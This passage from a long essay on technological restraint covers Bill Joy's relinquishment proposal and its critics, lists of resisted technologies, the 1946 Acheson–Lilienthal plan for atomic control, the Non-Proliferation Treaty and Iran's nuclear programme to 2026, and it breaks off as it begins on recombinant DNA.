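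Joy wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, because inspectors can measure radioactivity and tests are hard to hide. For the new technologies, he wanted something like the checks on biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering companies' computer networks as well as their premises. He expected companies to resist, and suggested new protections for intellectual property so that they could allow inspections without losing their secrets. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. He admitted that people would lose some privacy under these measures.

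However, the biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, as President Yeltsin effectively admitted in 1992, eight years before Joy's essay. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme, partly to protect its companies' trade secrets, the obstacle Joy had foreseen. The American decision of 1969 does show that a country can give up a weapon on its own. The chemical convention, which has inspectors, is a better model for the rest of his plan.

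### Lions and lambs

The mathematician John von Neumann had argued 45 years earlier that no plan of this kind could work. He was hardly neutral, having advised the Los Alamos laboratory on the bomb and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, but he took the danger as seriously as Joy did. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) argued that the industrial revolution had been tolerable because there was always more room to expand into. As machines grew more powerful, their effects spread over a larger territory and political units grew to match. By 1955 the effects reached the whole Earth, leaving no more room to expand.

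Von Neumann thought that banning the worst technologies would not help, because the branches of technology and the sciences beneath them are so intertwined. He concluded that in the long run only a halt to all technological progress would suffice. He wrote that people cannot "separate the lions from the lambs", and that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise the world. He guessed that any attempt to sort a field into useful and harmful subjects would fail within a decade. He also thought a ban on invention was so contrary to the spirit of industrial civilisation that only a disaster could bring one about, and even two world wars had not been enough. He wrote that the only safeguard left was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

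The history of chemical weapons suggests that he was partly wrong. Nerve agents came out of German research on insecticides in the 1930s, and the two still share much of their chemistry. Nearly every state has renounced nerve agents, yet farmers still spray insecticides. In July 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last declared stockpile of chemical weapons had been destroyed. Syria used sarin even after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the ban is far from perfect, but it has lasted much longer than a decade. States can therefore ban one product and keep another even when both depend on the same science. This is a better defense of a treaty against a weapon than of Joy's proposal, because Joy wanted to limit the knowledge too.

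Kurzweil (2000) quoted a version of the entanglement argument in *Promise and Peril*, then revealed that Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski argued that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because medicine alone depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computing. He concluded that people should give up all technology. Kurzweil accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, because he thought the benefits far greater than the harm.

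Kurzweil thought Joy's fears were plausible and often defended them against sceptics. He expected change to come faster than most people imagined, with the rate of fundamental innovation doubling every decade. Over a century, that adds up to roughly 15,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000 (his own figure is 20,000). But he rejected giving up whole fields. He pointed out that there is no single nanotechnology project to shut down, because miniaturisation in many industries is leading to it. A broad ban would push the work underground, leaving terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments because somebody else might misuse the methods.

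The covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna are an example of the benefits that a ban on nanotechnology could have prevented. They carry their genetic instructions in fat particles about 100 nanometres across, and a ban in 2000 could easily have covered the research behind them. Joy could fairly reply that he never wanted to ban such particles.

### "Fine-grained" relinquishment

Kurzweil proposed giving up particular designs instead. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that engineers should not build machines that can replicate in a natural environment. He also liked the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. In this scheme, replicating machines carry no copy of their own instructions and have to get them from a secure central server, so they would stop multiplying if they escaped.

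Giving up part of a technology works only if the danger lies in a part that engineers can leave out. An industrial machine does not need to survive in a forest, so its makers lose little by giving up that ability. Living cells carry their own instructions, and Kurzweil conceded that the broadcast architecture, in which replicators receive their instructions from a central source, is impossible in biology as it stands. It is hard to identify such a part in a superintelligence, because much the same ability would make it both useful and dangerous.

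Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that society can live with replicators. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he estimated, without giving a source, that antivirus software and prompt repairs kept the damage below 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers. He thought the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone strengthened his case. He argued that people are more willing to write viruses that don't kill, and that society is more relaxed in responding to them, so it would defend itself much harder against a lethal one.

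It probably would, but more effort can't fully make up for a lack of time. Engineers can send a software repair around the world within hours of an attack. In the covid-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine that December, which was very fast by historical standards. Even so, the World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021. Computer security also improved by learning from a long series of failures, but a society may not get a second try after a bad enough plague.

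### Who would comply

Max More, a philosopher who helped found a group of technological optimists called the Extropy Institute, argued in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy's plan would fail whether or not governments enforced it. He thought voluntary relinquishment was a utopian fantasy because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised both medical cures and military power. Adding coercion, he wrote, would turn it into a "frightening dystopia". More noted that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though they are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

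The nuclear record is better than More allowed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2025 nine did. More also asserted the dystopia without arguing for it, saying he would discuss authoritarian control in another essay. Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. For example, international inspectors visit chemical plants under a binding treaty, and hardly anyone living near one would say they live in a police state. But far more people have computers than there are chemical plants, and inspections are more intrusive when they cover more ordinary equipment.

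More's better argument was that if only responsible developers gave up the work, they would leave the field to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". Such a halt would remove the risk of accidents by careful developers, but it would also remove the protection their knowledge provides against everyone else. Total risk would rise if the lost protection outweighed the avoided accidents. More assumed that this protection is large, because he expected the danger to come mainly from malice or recklessness elsewhere. Joy worried at least as much about careful developers' own accidents, and wrote that a simple laboratory accident could end the world. The effect of a one-sided halt therefore depends heavily on whether accidents or attacks are the bigger threat, which may differ from one technology to the next.

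More and Joy also had different values. More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge possible loss justifies almost any precaution if one assumes the precaution requires little sacrifice. He thought relinquishment would lead to a great many deaths, since ageing and disease kill people every day and the technologies might cure them. He added that relinquishment would not necessarily be the right choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because mere survival is not enough, though most voters would probably not share that view.

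### Society as a brake

Joy had written that the world was hurtling forward with no brakes. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought he saw none because he was looking only at the technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) write that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Laws, protests, markets and professional habits shape a technology as it spreads, and the technology in turn shapes them.

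*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) uses nuclear power as its main example. In 1940 a physicist named R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat people's homes and drive their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power stations by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Technical problems, costs, protesters and regulators had all limited the industry's growth. Genetically modified crops had also looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers in Europe and farmers in India turned against them.

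Brown and Duguid made a similar argument about replication, using Thomas Malthus as an example. In 1798 he claimed that population could double every 25 years, while food supply could only grow by the same fixed amount in that time. Two centuries contain eight such periods, so population would grow 2⁸ = 256-fold and food only 1 + 8 = 9-fold. In reality population grew about sixfold and food kept up, because farming improved and families became smaller. Brown and Duguid concluded that replication always depends on an environment, and that people can change the environment. They added that a virus that is too efficient kills its host and so can no longer spread. HIV is a counterexample, because without treatment it kills almost everyone it infects, but it takes years to do so and has spread around the world.

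They also used Malthus to warn against overreaction. His prediction supplied a rationale for the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain, and they feared that exaggerated threats from technology might make civil liberties look like a luxury. They still thanked Joy for raising the alarm, since predicting a disaster may lead people to prevent it. This makes their reply less of a refutation than it looks, because if society restrains technology when people like Joy demand it, his essay was part of the process they were describing.

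Farmers planted about 44 million hectares of genetically modified crops in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019, though most of Europe still grows almost none. Public resistance influenced where the technology spread and what it cost, but didn't stop it. Such resistance also takes years to build, so it could come too late for a technology whose abilities double in months.

### Does everything that can be built get built?

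Kurzweil called nanotechnology inevitable, and More thought nobody could prevent the rise of non-biological intelligence. Both relied on the common belief that if a technology is possible and profitable, somebody will build it. One way to test this belief is to look for technologies that people had good reason to build but didn't.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, began collecting such cases in the early 2020s. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, reading and asking around, then chose promising ones to study. By October 2023, the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* listed three investigated cases.

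| Case | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed even early experiments |
| Nuclear power in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, and local protests that grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers on purpose to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives, for covid-19 alone | Ethics boards that get the blame for harm and little credit for benefits |

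These are order-of-magnitude guesses. For the vaccine trials, AI Impacts' own summary of lessons, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives the figures only as many thousands of lives and billions or trillions of dollars.

The summary attributes much of the restraint to social norms, especially norms against breaking safety regulations. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of the regulator would have lost its standing in medicine as well as its licence. Scientists have particular influence while a field is young. Research on geoengineering was close to taboo until the editor of a leading climate journal broke with this norm in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than 20-fold after two years. Restraint can also sustain itself. When regulation and protest slowed the building of reactors from about 1970, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build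 them cheaply, so nuclear power stayed expensive and became easier to reject.

AI Impacts gives a good reason to doubt its own cases. It is often unclear whether anybody was really tempted. Faster vaccines would have saved society a fortune, but it is not clear that Pfizer or Moderna could have collected much of it, because demand was not changing fast enough for a couple of months to matter much to them. The temptation in these cases might have been worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. Many people expect to make a great deal of money from AI, and they can keep a much larger share of it than the vaccine makers could.

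These cases show that societies can hold back a valuable technology, but in at least two of the three they may have been wrong to do so. AI Impacts thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is badly mistaken, and its estimates imply that the delay in vaccine testing led to many deaths.

Some of the restraint is also weakening. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, but in 2025 their government approved a draft law to bring it back. That year, the company Stardust raised $60 million to develop particles that would reflect sunlight away from the Earth.

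Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, examined a wider range of cases. He defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely from development, or at least from use. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), he reports that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. His longlist of about 160 candidate cases includes restraint that one actor chose alone, that several agreed on, or that outsiders imposed. The list is unfinished, many entries need more research, and he calls the ratings of how strong each restraint was subjective. Maas concludes that stopping the development of advanced AI deserves study as an option, but not that the world should do it.

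### What a list of unbuilt technologies can prove

One case of lasting restraint is enough to refute the claim that people always build what they can. A list of cases can't show how often restraint succeeds, though, because both projects looked for successes and nobody has counted the tempting technologies that people built. If people held back from 160 technologies, restraint would be normal if there had been 200 tempting ones, but it would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if there had been 20,000.

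The lists may miss many cases, because an idea that researchers quietly dropped at an early stage leaves few records. They may also include technologies that didn't work well enough. For example, the electric car lost to the petrol car in the early twentieth century, when batteries were heavy and stored little energy, and it came back once batteries improved. A historian can still find cultural reasons for the early loss, such as the idea that petrol engines were more manly.

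It is also hard to tell whether a technology will never be built or just hasn't been built yet. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a certain forbidden technology, the chance that it remains unbuilt is about 28 per cent after 25 years (0.95²⁵) and 0.6 per cent after a century. A list of technologies that people have resisted for a few decades is therefore compatible with von Neumann's claim, which was about the long run. But the list is evidence against the claim that a 20-year delay is impossible, and such a delay may be well worth having.

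The number of possible builders matters as much as the number of years. If ten actors could build something and each has a 10 per cent chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 65 per cent. With 100 such actors, it is practically certain. Most of the cases on these lists could tolerate a few violations, since two reactors built against the world's wishes do about twice the harm of one. AI Impacts points out that one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still fail.

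### Joy's forecasts a quarter of a century later

Joy was right about the growth of computing power. He expected that by 2030 ordinary machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means doubling every 18 months. A top consumer graphics card of 2025 performs about 100 trillion calculations a second, compared with very roughly a billion for a good personal computer of 2000. That is 100,000-fold growth in 25 years, almost exactly the rate he predicted. But he expected this growth to come from circuits made of single molecules, which he thought would become enormously profitable within the decade. The industry kept improving silicon instead, and in 2002 Bell Labs dismissed a leading researcher in molecular electronics for inventing his data.

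Joy thought that the nanotechnology breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. Restraint was not the reason, because the American government launched a national nanotechnology programme in 2000 and has spent more than $40 billion on the field since then. In 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators. Brown and Duguid had rightly warned that a simulation is a long way from a working device.

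Biology has moved in the direction Joy feared. In 2002 researchers in New York announced that they had made live poliovirus using DNA ordered by mail, and in 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000. Both teams were skilled scientists in proper laboratories, and the FBI also blamed a trained scientist, at an army laboratory, for the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Nobody has yet carried out a mass-casualty attack with an engineered germ, and whether a laboratory accident started the covid-19 pandemic is still disputed.

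Joy gave 2030 as the date for a robot that could found a "robot species". That year has not arrived, and no machine can yet build copies of itself unaided. His critics did worse in judging what computers would learn to do. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They gave no date, but language models had disproved the part about language by the early 2020s. Brown and Duguid also cited experts at a robotics conference in 2000, who rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five.

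Joy worried about robots that replicate in the physical world and considered runaway copying inside computers a nuisance at worst, but the most capable AI has come as software. He also expected knowledge alone to be enough, with no need for large facilities, whereas companies train this AI on thousands of specialised chips in very large data centres. For now, training a leading model is more like enriching uranium than brewing a virus. That should make it easier to restrain than he feared, although AI Impacts notes that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Joy's description fits better after training, when all anyone needs is a copy of the model file.

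## The 1946 plan to separate safe from dangerous atomic work

In early 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, five American consultants tried to design a system of international control based on the fact that every bomb requires uranium ore and large plants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, chaired the group. Its leading scientist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They reported to a State Department committee under Dean Acheson, so their report is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

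Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, divided atomic work into "dangerous" activities, which an international authority would own and run, and "safe" ones, which nations and companies could carry on themselves. They rejected the suggestion that the world should abandon the whole field and outlaw further research, partly because they expected great benefits for medicine and science, and partly because they thought attempts to suppress inquiry always failed and led to institutions like the Inquisition and the Gestapo.

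### Why inspectors would not be enough

The consultants first considered a scheme in which nations would build their own atomic plants and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. After several weeks' study, they agreed unanimously that this would not work.

Part of the difficulty was technical, because much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that produces power can also produce plutonium, so an inspector has to find out what the owners intend to do with it. This takes many inspectors, and the consultants cited an estimate of 300 for a single plant of one type that enriches uranium (raises the share of uranium-235, the rare form that can sustain a chain reaction). The inspectors would have to check on people, including scientists and probably students, as well as meters.

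The consultants doubted that good people would take such a job. They thought it would attract the kind of men who had joined the prohibition squads of the 1920s, while the best engineers would go where they could build something. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors couldn't look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The people who first studied nuclear verification in detail did not find it easy, though Joy later called nuclear weapons a fairly easy case for verification.

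The consultants thought the main difficulty was political, because countries that ran their own plants would remain rivals. Every search would publicly cast doubt on a nation's honesty, and sooner or later somebody would bribe or threaten an inspector. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

The consultants still wanted inspection, but they wanted to make the inspectors' job simpler. If only the international authority could lawfully mine or enrich uranium, a mine or enrichment plant in anyone else's hands would be a "red light", whatever its owner said about its purpose.

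Suppose that 5 per cent of countries secretly want a bomb, that all of those build an enrichment plant, and that half of the peaceful countries build one too because it is legal and useful. If inspectors discover a plant, there is a 9.5 per cent chance that its owner wants a bomb (0.05 ÷ 0.525). If enrichment is illegal and only 1 per cent of peaceful countries would build a plant anyway, the chance is 84 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.0595). The ban alone accounts for the difference, since the plant and the inspectors' skill are the same in both cases. These figures are invented, but any plausible figures would show a similar contrast.

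### The two lists

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if, as it stood or after subtle alterations, it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into uranium-235 or plutonium, and making a weapon from either of these.

| Activity | Class in 1946 | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | The international authority |
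| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | The international authority |
| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Anybody |
| Small research reactors running on "denatured" fuel | Safe | Nations and companies, under licence |
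| Large power reactors running on "denatured" fuel | Safe, but marginal | Nations and companies, under licence and supervision |

The consultants argued that the authority should study explosives because only the best-informed body in the world could tell where the line between safe and dangerous work lay. They expected that line to move, and said that no agency deserved trust unless it could keep redrawing it.

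The safe list also depended on the dangerous one, because safe reactors would burn fuel that only dangerous plants could make. Those plants would also produce about as much power as the safe reactors. Banning the dangerous work would therefore have ended most of the safe work too. The consultants dealt with this by changing who did the dangerous work.

They thought the plan was feasible because uranium was a bottleneck. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. They wrote that control would have been vastly harder if atomic energy had come from clay or iron, the situation Bostrom later imagined in "easy nukes". The bottleneck has lasted eight decades, longer than the one or two they hoped for. They also thought nobody could reproduce nuclear fusion on Earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later. Hydrogen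 bombs need fissile material as well, so a control system based on uranium would still have covered them. Advocates of controls on AI hope that specialised chips can serve as a similar bottleneck.

The authority could not have defended its plants against their host countries. The consultants therefore proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones. The plan offered early warning and a roughly equal start in any new arms race. It would also have put bomb-capable plants in countries that had none, which is a real drawback if one expects the system to collapse.

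### Denatured fuel

The safe list relied heavily on denaturing, which meant mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element. The mixture would still work in a reactor but would be unsuitable for a bomb. Because isotopes of an element are chemically identical, separating them again would require a complex plant. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

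The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and newspaper readers could easily conclude that science had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. Twelve days later, 12 Manhattan Project scientists corrected this impression in a statement included in the US Department of State's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Two of the five consultants, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, signed it. The scientists said that denaturing alone could not make a control system safe and that in some cases it would only make a weapon less effective. Building a separation plant and processing enough material would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant would need only months, so they advised against counting on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed.

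Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the 1940s negotiations, describe denaturing as a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out, and think its planners could plausibly have seen this at the time. That is fair for plutonium, since no practical mixture proved to be a reliable barrier and inspectors today treat nearly all plutonium as potentially usable in weapons. But it is too harsh for uranium, because most power reactors run on uranium with only a few per cent of uranium-235, and a country can't make a bomb from that without enriching it further. Diluted uranium is therefore safe as long as its owner has no enrichment plant, much as the 12 scientists said.

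With hindsight, the consultants put some reactors on the wrong list. The error was serious because the plan's appeal to industry depended on the power reactors. A more realistic list would have given the international authority much more of the nuclear power business, or required many more of the inspections the consultants wanted to avoid.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 by offering the delegates "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan considerably, partly because he refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for its authors.

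He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He left mining and refining largely to private companies. This weakened the plan's best idea, because a mine that the authority didn't run would no longer be a warning in itself. He also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet uranium resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

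Zaidi and Dafoe call this last change a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same criticism in 1946. He said the Russians had only two bargaining cards, secrecy about their research and about their uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

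The problem of sequence predated Baruch. The original report left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and it treated the order of steps as a matter for negotiators that would not affect whether the plan could work. Acheson's committee considered disclosure mainly from the American side, estimating that the first release of information might save a capable rival up to one year out of five. Whichever country gave up its secrets or its weapons first would be exposed until the other followed, and no ordering of the steps avoided this.

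The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that classified atomic work by its product, whereas the American plan classified it by process. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, but each would keep its own mines and reactors. Violators would face punishment under their own country's laws, and the veto would remain. In practice, the United States would have had to disarm first under the Soviet plan, while the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory first under the American plan.

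Baruch and Gromyko argued mostly about the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this focus was a mistake, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which no UN vote could prevent or guarantee. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

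Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted to keep a monopoly that they expected to last. They knew surprisingly little about the arsenal behind it. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that they had far better records from the American side.

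They also identify an obstacle that would have remained even with more trusting leaders. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to its air force. Stalin had reason to worry, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack in the following years.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Indian test

The arrangement that eventually replaced the plan was close to the one the consultants had rejected. From the mid-1950s the United States and other suppliers sold reactors abroad for peaceful use, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to promote nuclear energy and inspect its use. The agency owned no mines and ran no power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, made inspection compulsory for nearly every country that joined.

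The treaty permits or forbids atomic work according to its purpose. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire any, and accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. In return they have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. They may mine uranium, enrich it and extract plutonium, all of which the 1946 plan classed as dangerous.

The treaty also divides countries into two groups. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. India objected to this division and never signed.

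On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States, on the condition that India used them for peaceful purposes. There were no international inspections of the reactor. India said it had kept its promise because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

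This sounded less absurd then than it does now. The United States had spent years studying how to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 100 for civilian purposes. The treaty's drafters had seen the difficulty and banned members without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. Canada's older contract had no such clause. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said the test had not been all that peaceful.

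Under the 1946 plan, India could not lawfully have run a plutonium-producing reactor or extracted the plutonium, so nobody would have needed to argue about the word "peaceful". After India's test, the supplier countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrain exports, particularly of enrichment and plutonium-extraction technology. This in effect restored part of the plan's list of dangerous activities, but through export controls that the buyers had no say in.

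Iraq later showed the weakness of inspections under the treaty. It was a member, and the IAEA regularly visited its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. The agency has since asked for wider powers, including access to undeclared sites, but each country decides whether to grant them.

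### Iran

Iran has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and says the treaty gives it a right to enrich uranium. The treaty doesn't mention enrichment, so the dispute has always been about intentions. After Iranian exiles revealed an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Western governments concluded that Iran wanted at least the option of building a bomb, though Iran has always denied this.

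The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers dealt with this by setting numerical limits. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep only a small stock. Inspectors could measure both without guessing at motives, which was roughly what the consultants had wanted in 1946. The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and reached 60 per cent in 2021, which is technically close to the 90 per cent usual for weapons.

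Iran says it needs this uranium, including the 60 per cent stock, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). That is hard to believe, since Iran has no such vessels. But the treaty bans nuclear explosives, not military engines, and standard inspection agreements let a member withdraw material from inspection for use in those engines. Because these rules depend on what the material is for, they leave room for explanations like Iran's.

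The IAEA's inspectors were doing their job well until June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they visited Iranian sites almost daily, and they knew that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Iran shut the inspectors out of those sites, and the IAEA has since been unable to verify the location of that uranium or of Iran's 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium.

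The IAEA has never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. The heaviest fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting Iran's nuclear work never got under way. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). The agency wrote in November that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, but it had no evidence either way. Iran says inspections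 cannot resume until the American military threat ends (JNS, *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material*, 2026). In mid-November American aircraft were still striking Iranian missile sites.

Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes. Whether or not that is true, the accusation illustrates the problem that Zaidi and Dafoe describe in the Soviet case. A country that expects an attack has a reason to hide its plants even if it has no bomb programme, and its rivals then have a reason to assume that it is building a bomb.

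The United States demands that Iran give up its enriched uranium or dilute it. Dilution is the same as denaturing, so the warning of April 1946 still applies. How much delay it provides depends on whether a plant somewhere can reverse it.

### How much credit the treaty deserves

President Kennedy's warning of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries in the 1970s, against nine today, was one of several that he gave.

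| Date | Kennedy's figure | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10 to 20 (said in 1960) | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 (said in 1963) | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 to 20 (said in 1963) | 7, counting India |

The treaty deserves less credit for the difference than its supporters often give it, as the first row shows. Four countries had tested a bomb by October 1960, when Kennedy predicted 6 to 16 more within about four years. Only China followed, so his figure was at least six times too high, even though the treaty did not exist yet. If his 1963 warning of 11 to 21 newcomers was too high by the same factor of 6 to 16, the corrected forecast is between one and four. Three had arrived by 1975, so on this crude reckoning the treaty explains little of the difference up to that date. Kennedy was also trying to win support for a test ban and other controls, and in 1960 he spoke of countries with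 the "capacity" for nuclear weapons, which a country could have without deciding to build them.

The record since 1975 is more impressive. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that about 40 countries had the knowledge to build nuclear weapons. Only three have built their first since 1975: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. If there had been 40 capable countries throughout those 50 years, each would have had about a 0.15 per cent chance per year of building one. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned those left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

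Something has clearly held countries back, but the treaty is only one possible cause. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s. Bombs are expensive, and a country that starts building one may provoke an attack before it finishes. The record of the treaty's members also tends to make it look more effective than it is, because countries determined to have the bomb could stay out. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, and South Africa joined only after giving up its weapons. North Korea joined, but it cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

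The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for this self-selection in a 2016 statistical study, and still found that countries that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such adjustments are never complete, since nobody can fully measure how much a government wanted a bomb before it signed. But the result makes sense. South Korea ratified in 1975 under American and Canadian pressure, and it would have been harder to demand that it give up the bomb without a treaty for it to join. Inspections also reassure a country's neighbours, who might otherwise start their own programmes.

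The treaty did much less about existing arsenals. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when it came into force and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, mainly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made separate agreements.

The 1946 consultants were therefore partly too pessimistic about inspection. They saw no hope of safety if nations ran their own dangerous plants, yet most countries with such plants have not built bombs. They were right about the minority that wanted a bomb, or whose rivals believed they did. Inspectors could count those countries' uranium but could not determine what it was for.

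## Recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria: restraint begun by scientists

The consultants of 1946 could build their plan around uranium because it was scarce. Genetic engineering had no such bottleneck when biologists began to worry about it in the early 1970s, since ordinary university laboratories already had the bacteria, the enzymes and the skill. The scientists doing the experiments called a halt themselves, without any government asking them to. Half a century later, another group did the same for mirror bacteria, which nobody has made.

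### The letter of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. For example, they might cut a gene out of a frog's DNA with an enzyme, splice it into a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry besides their main chromosome) and put the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the frog gene every time it divides. Talbot points out in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the bacterium remains almost entirely bacterial, because the foreign DNA usually adds less than one part in a thousand.

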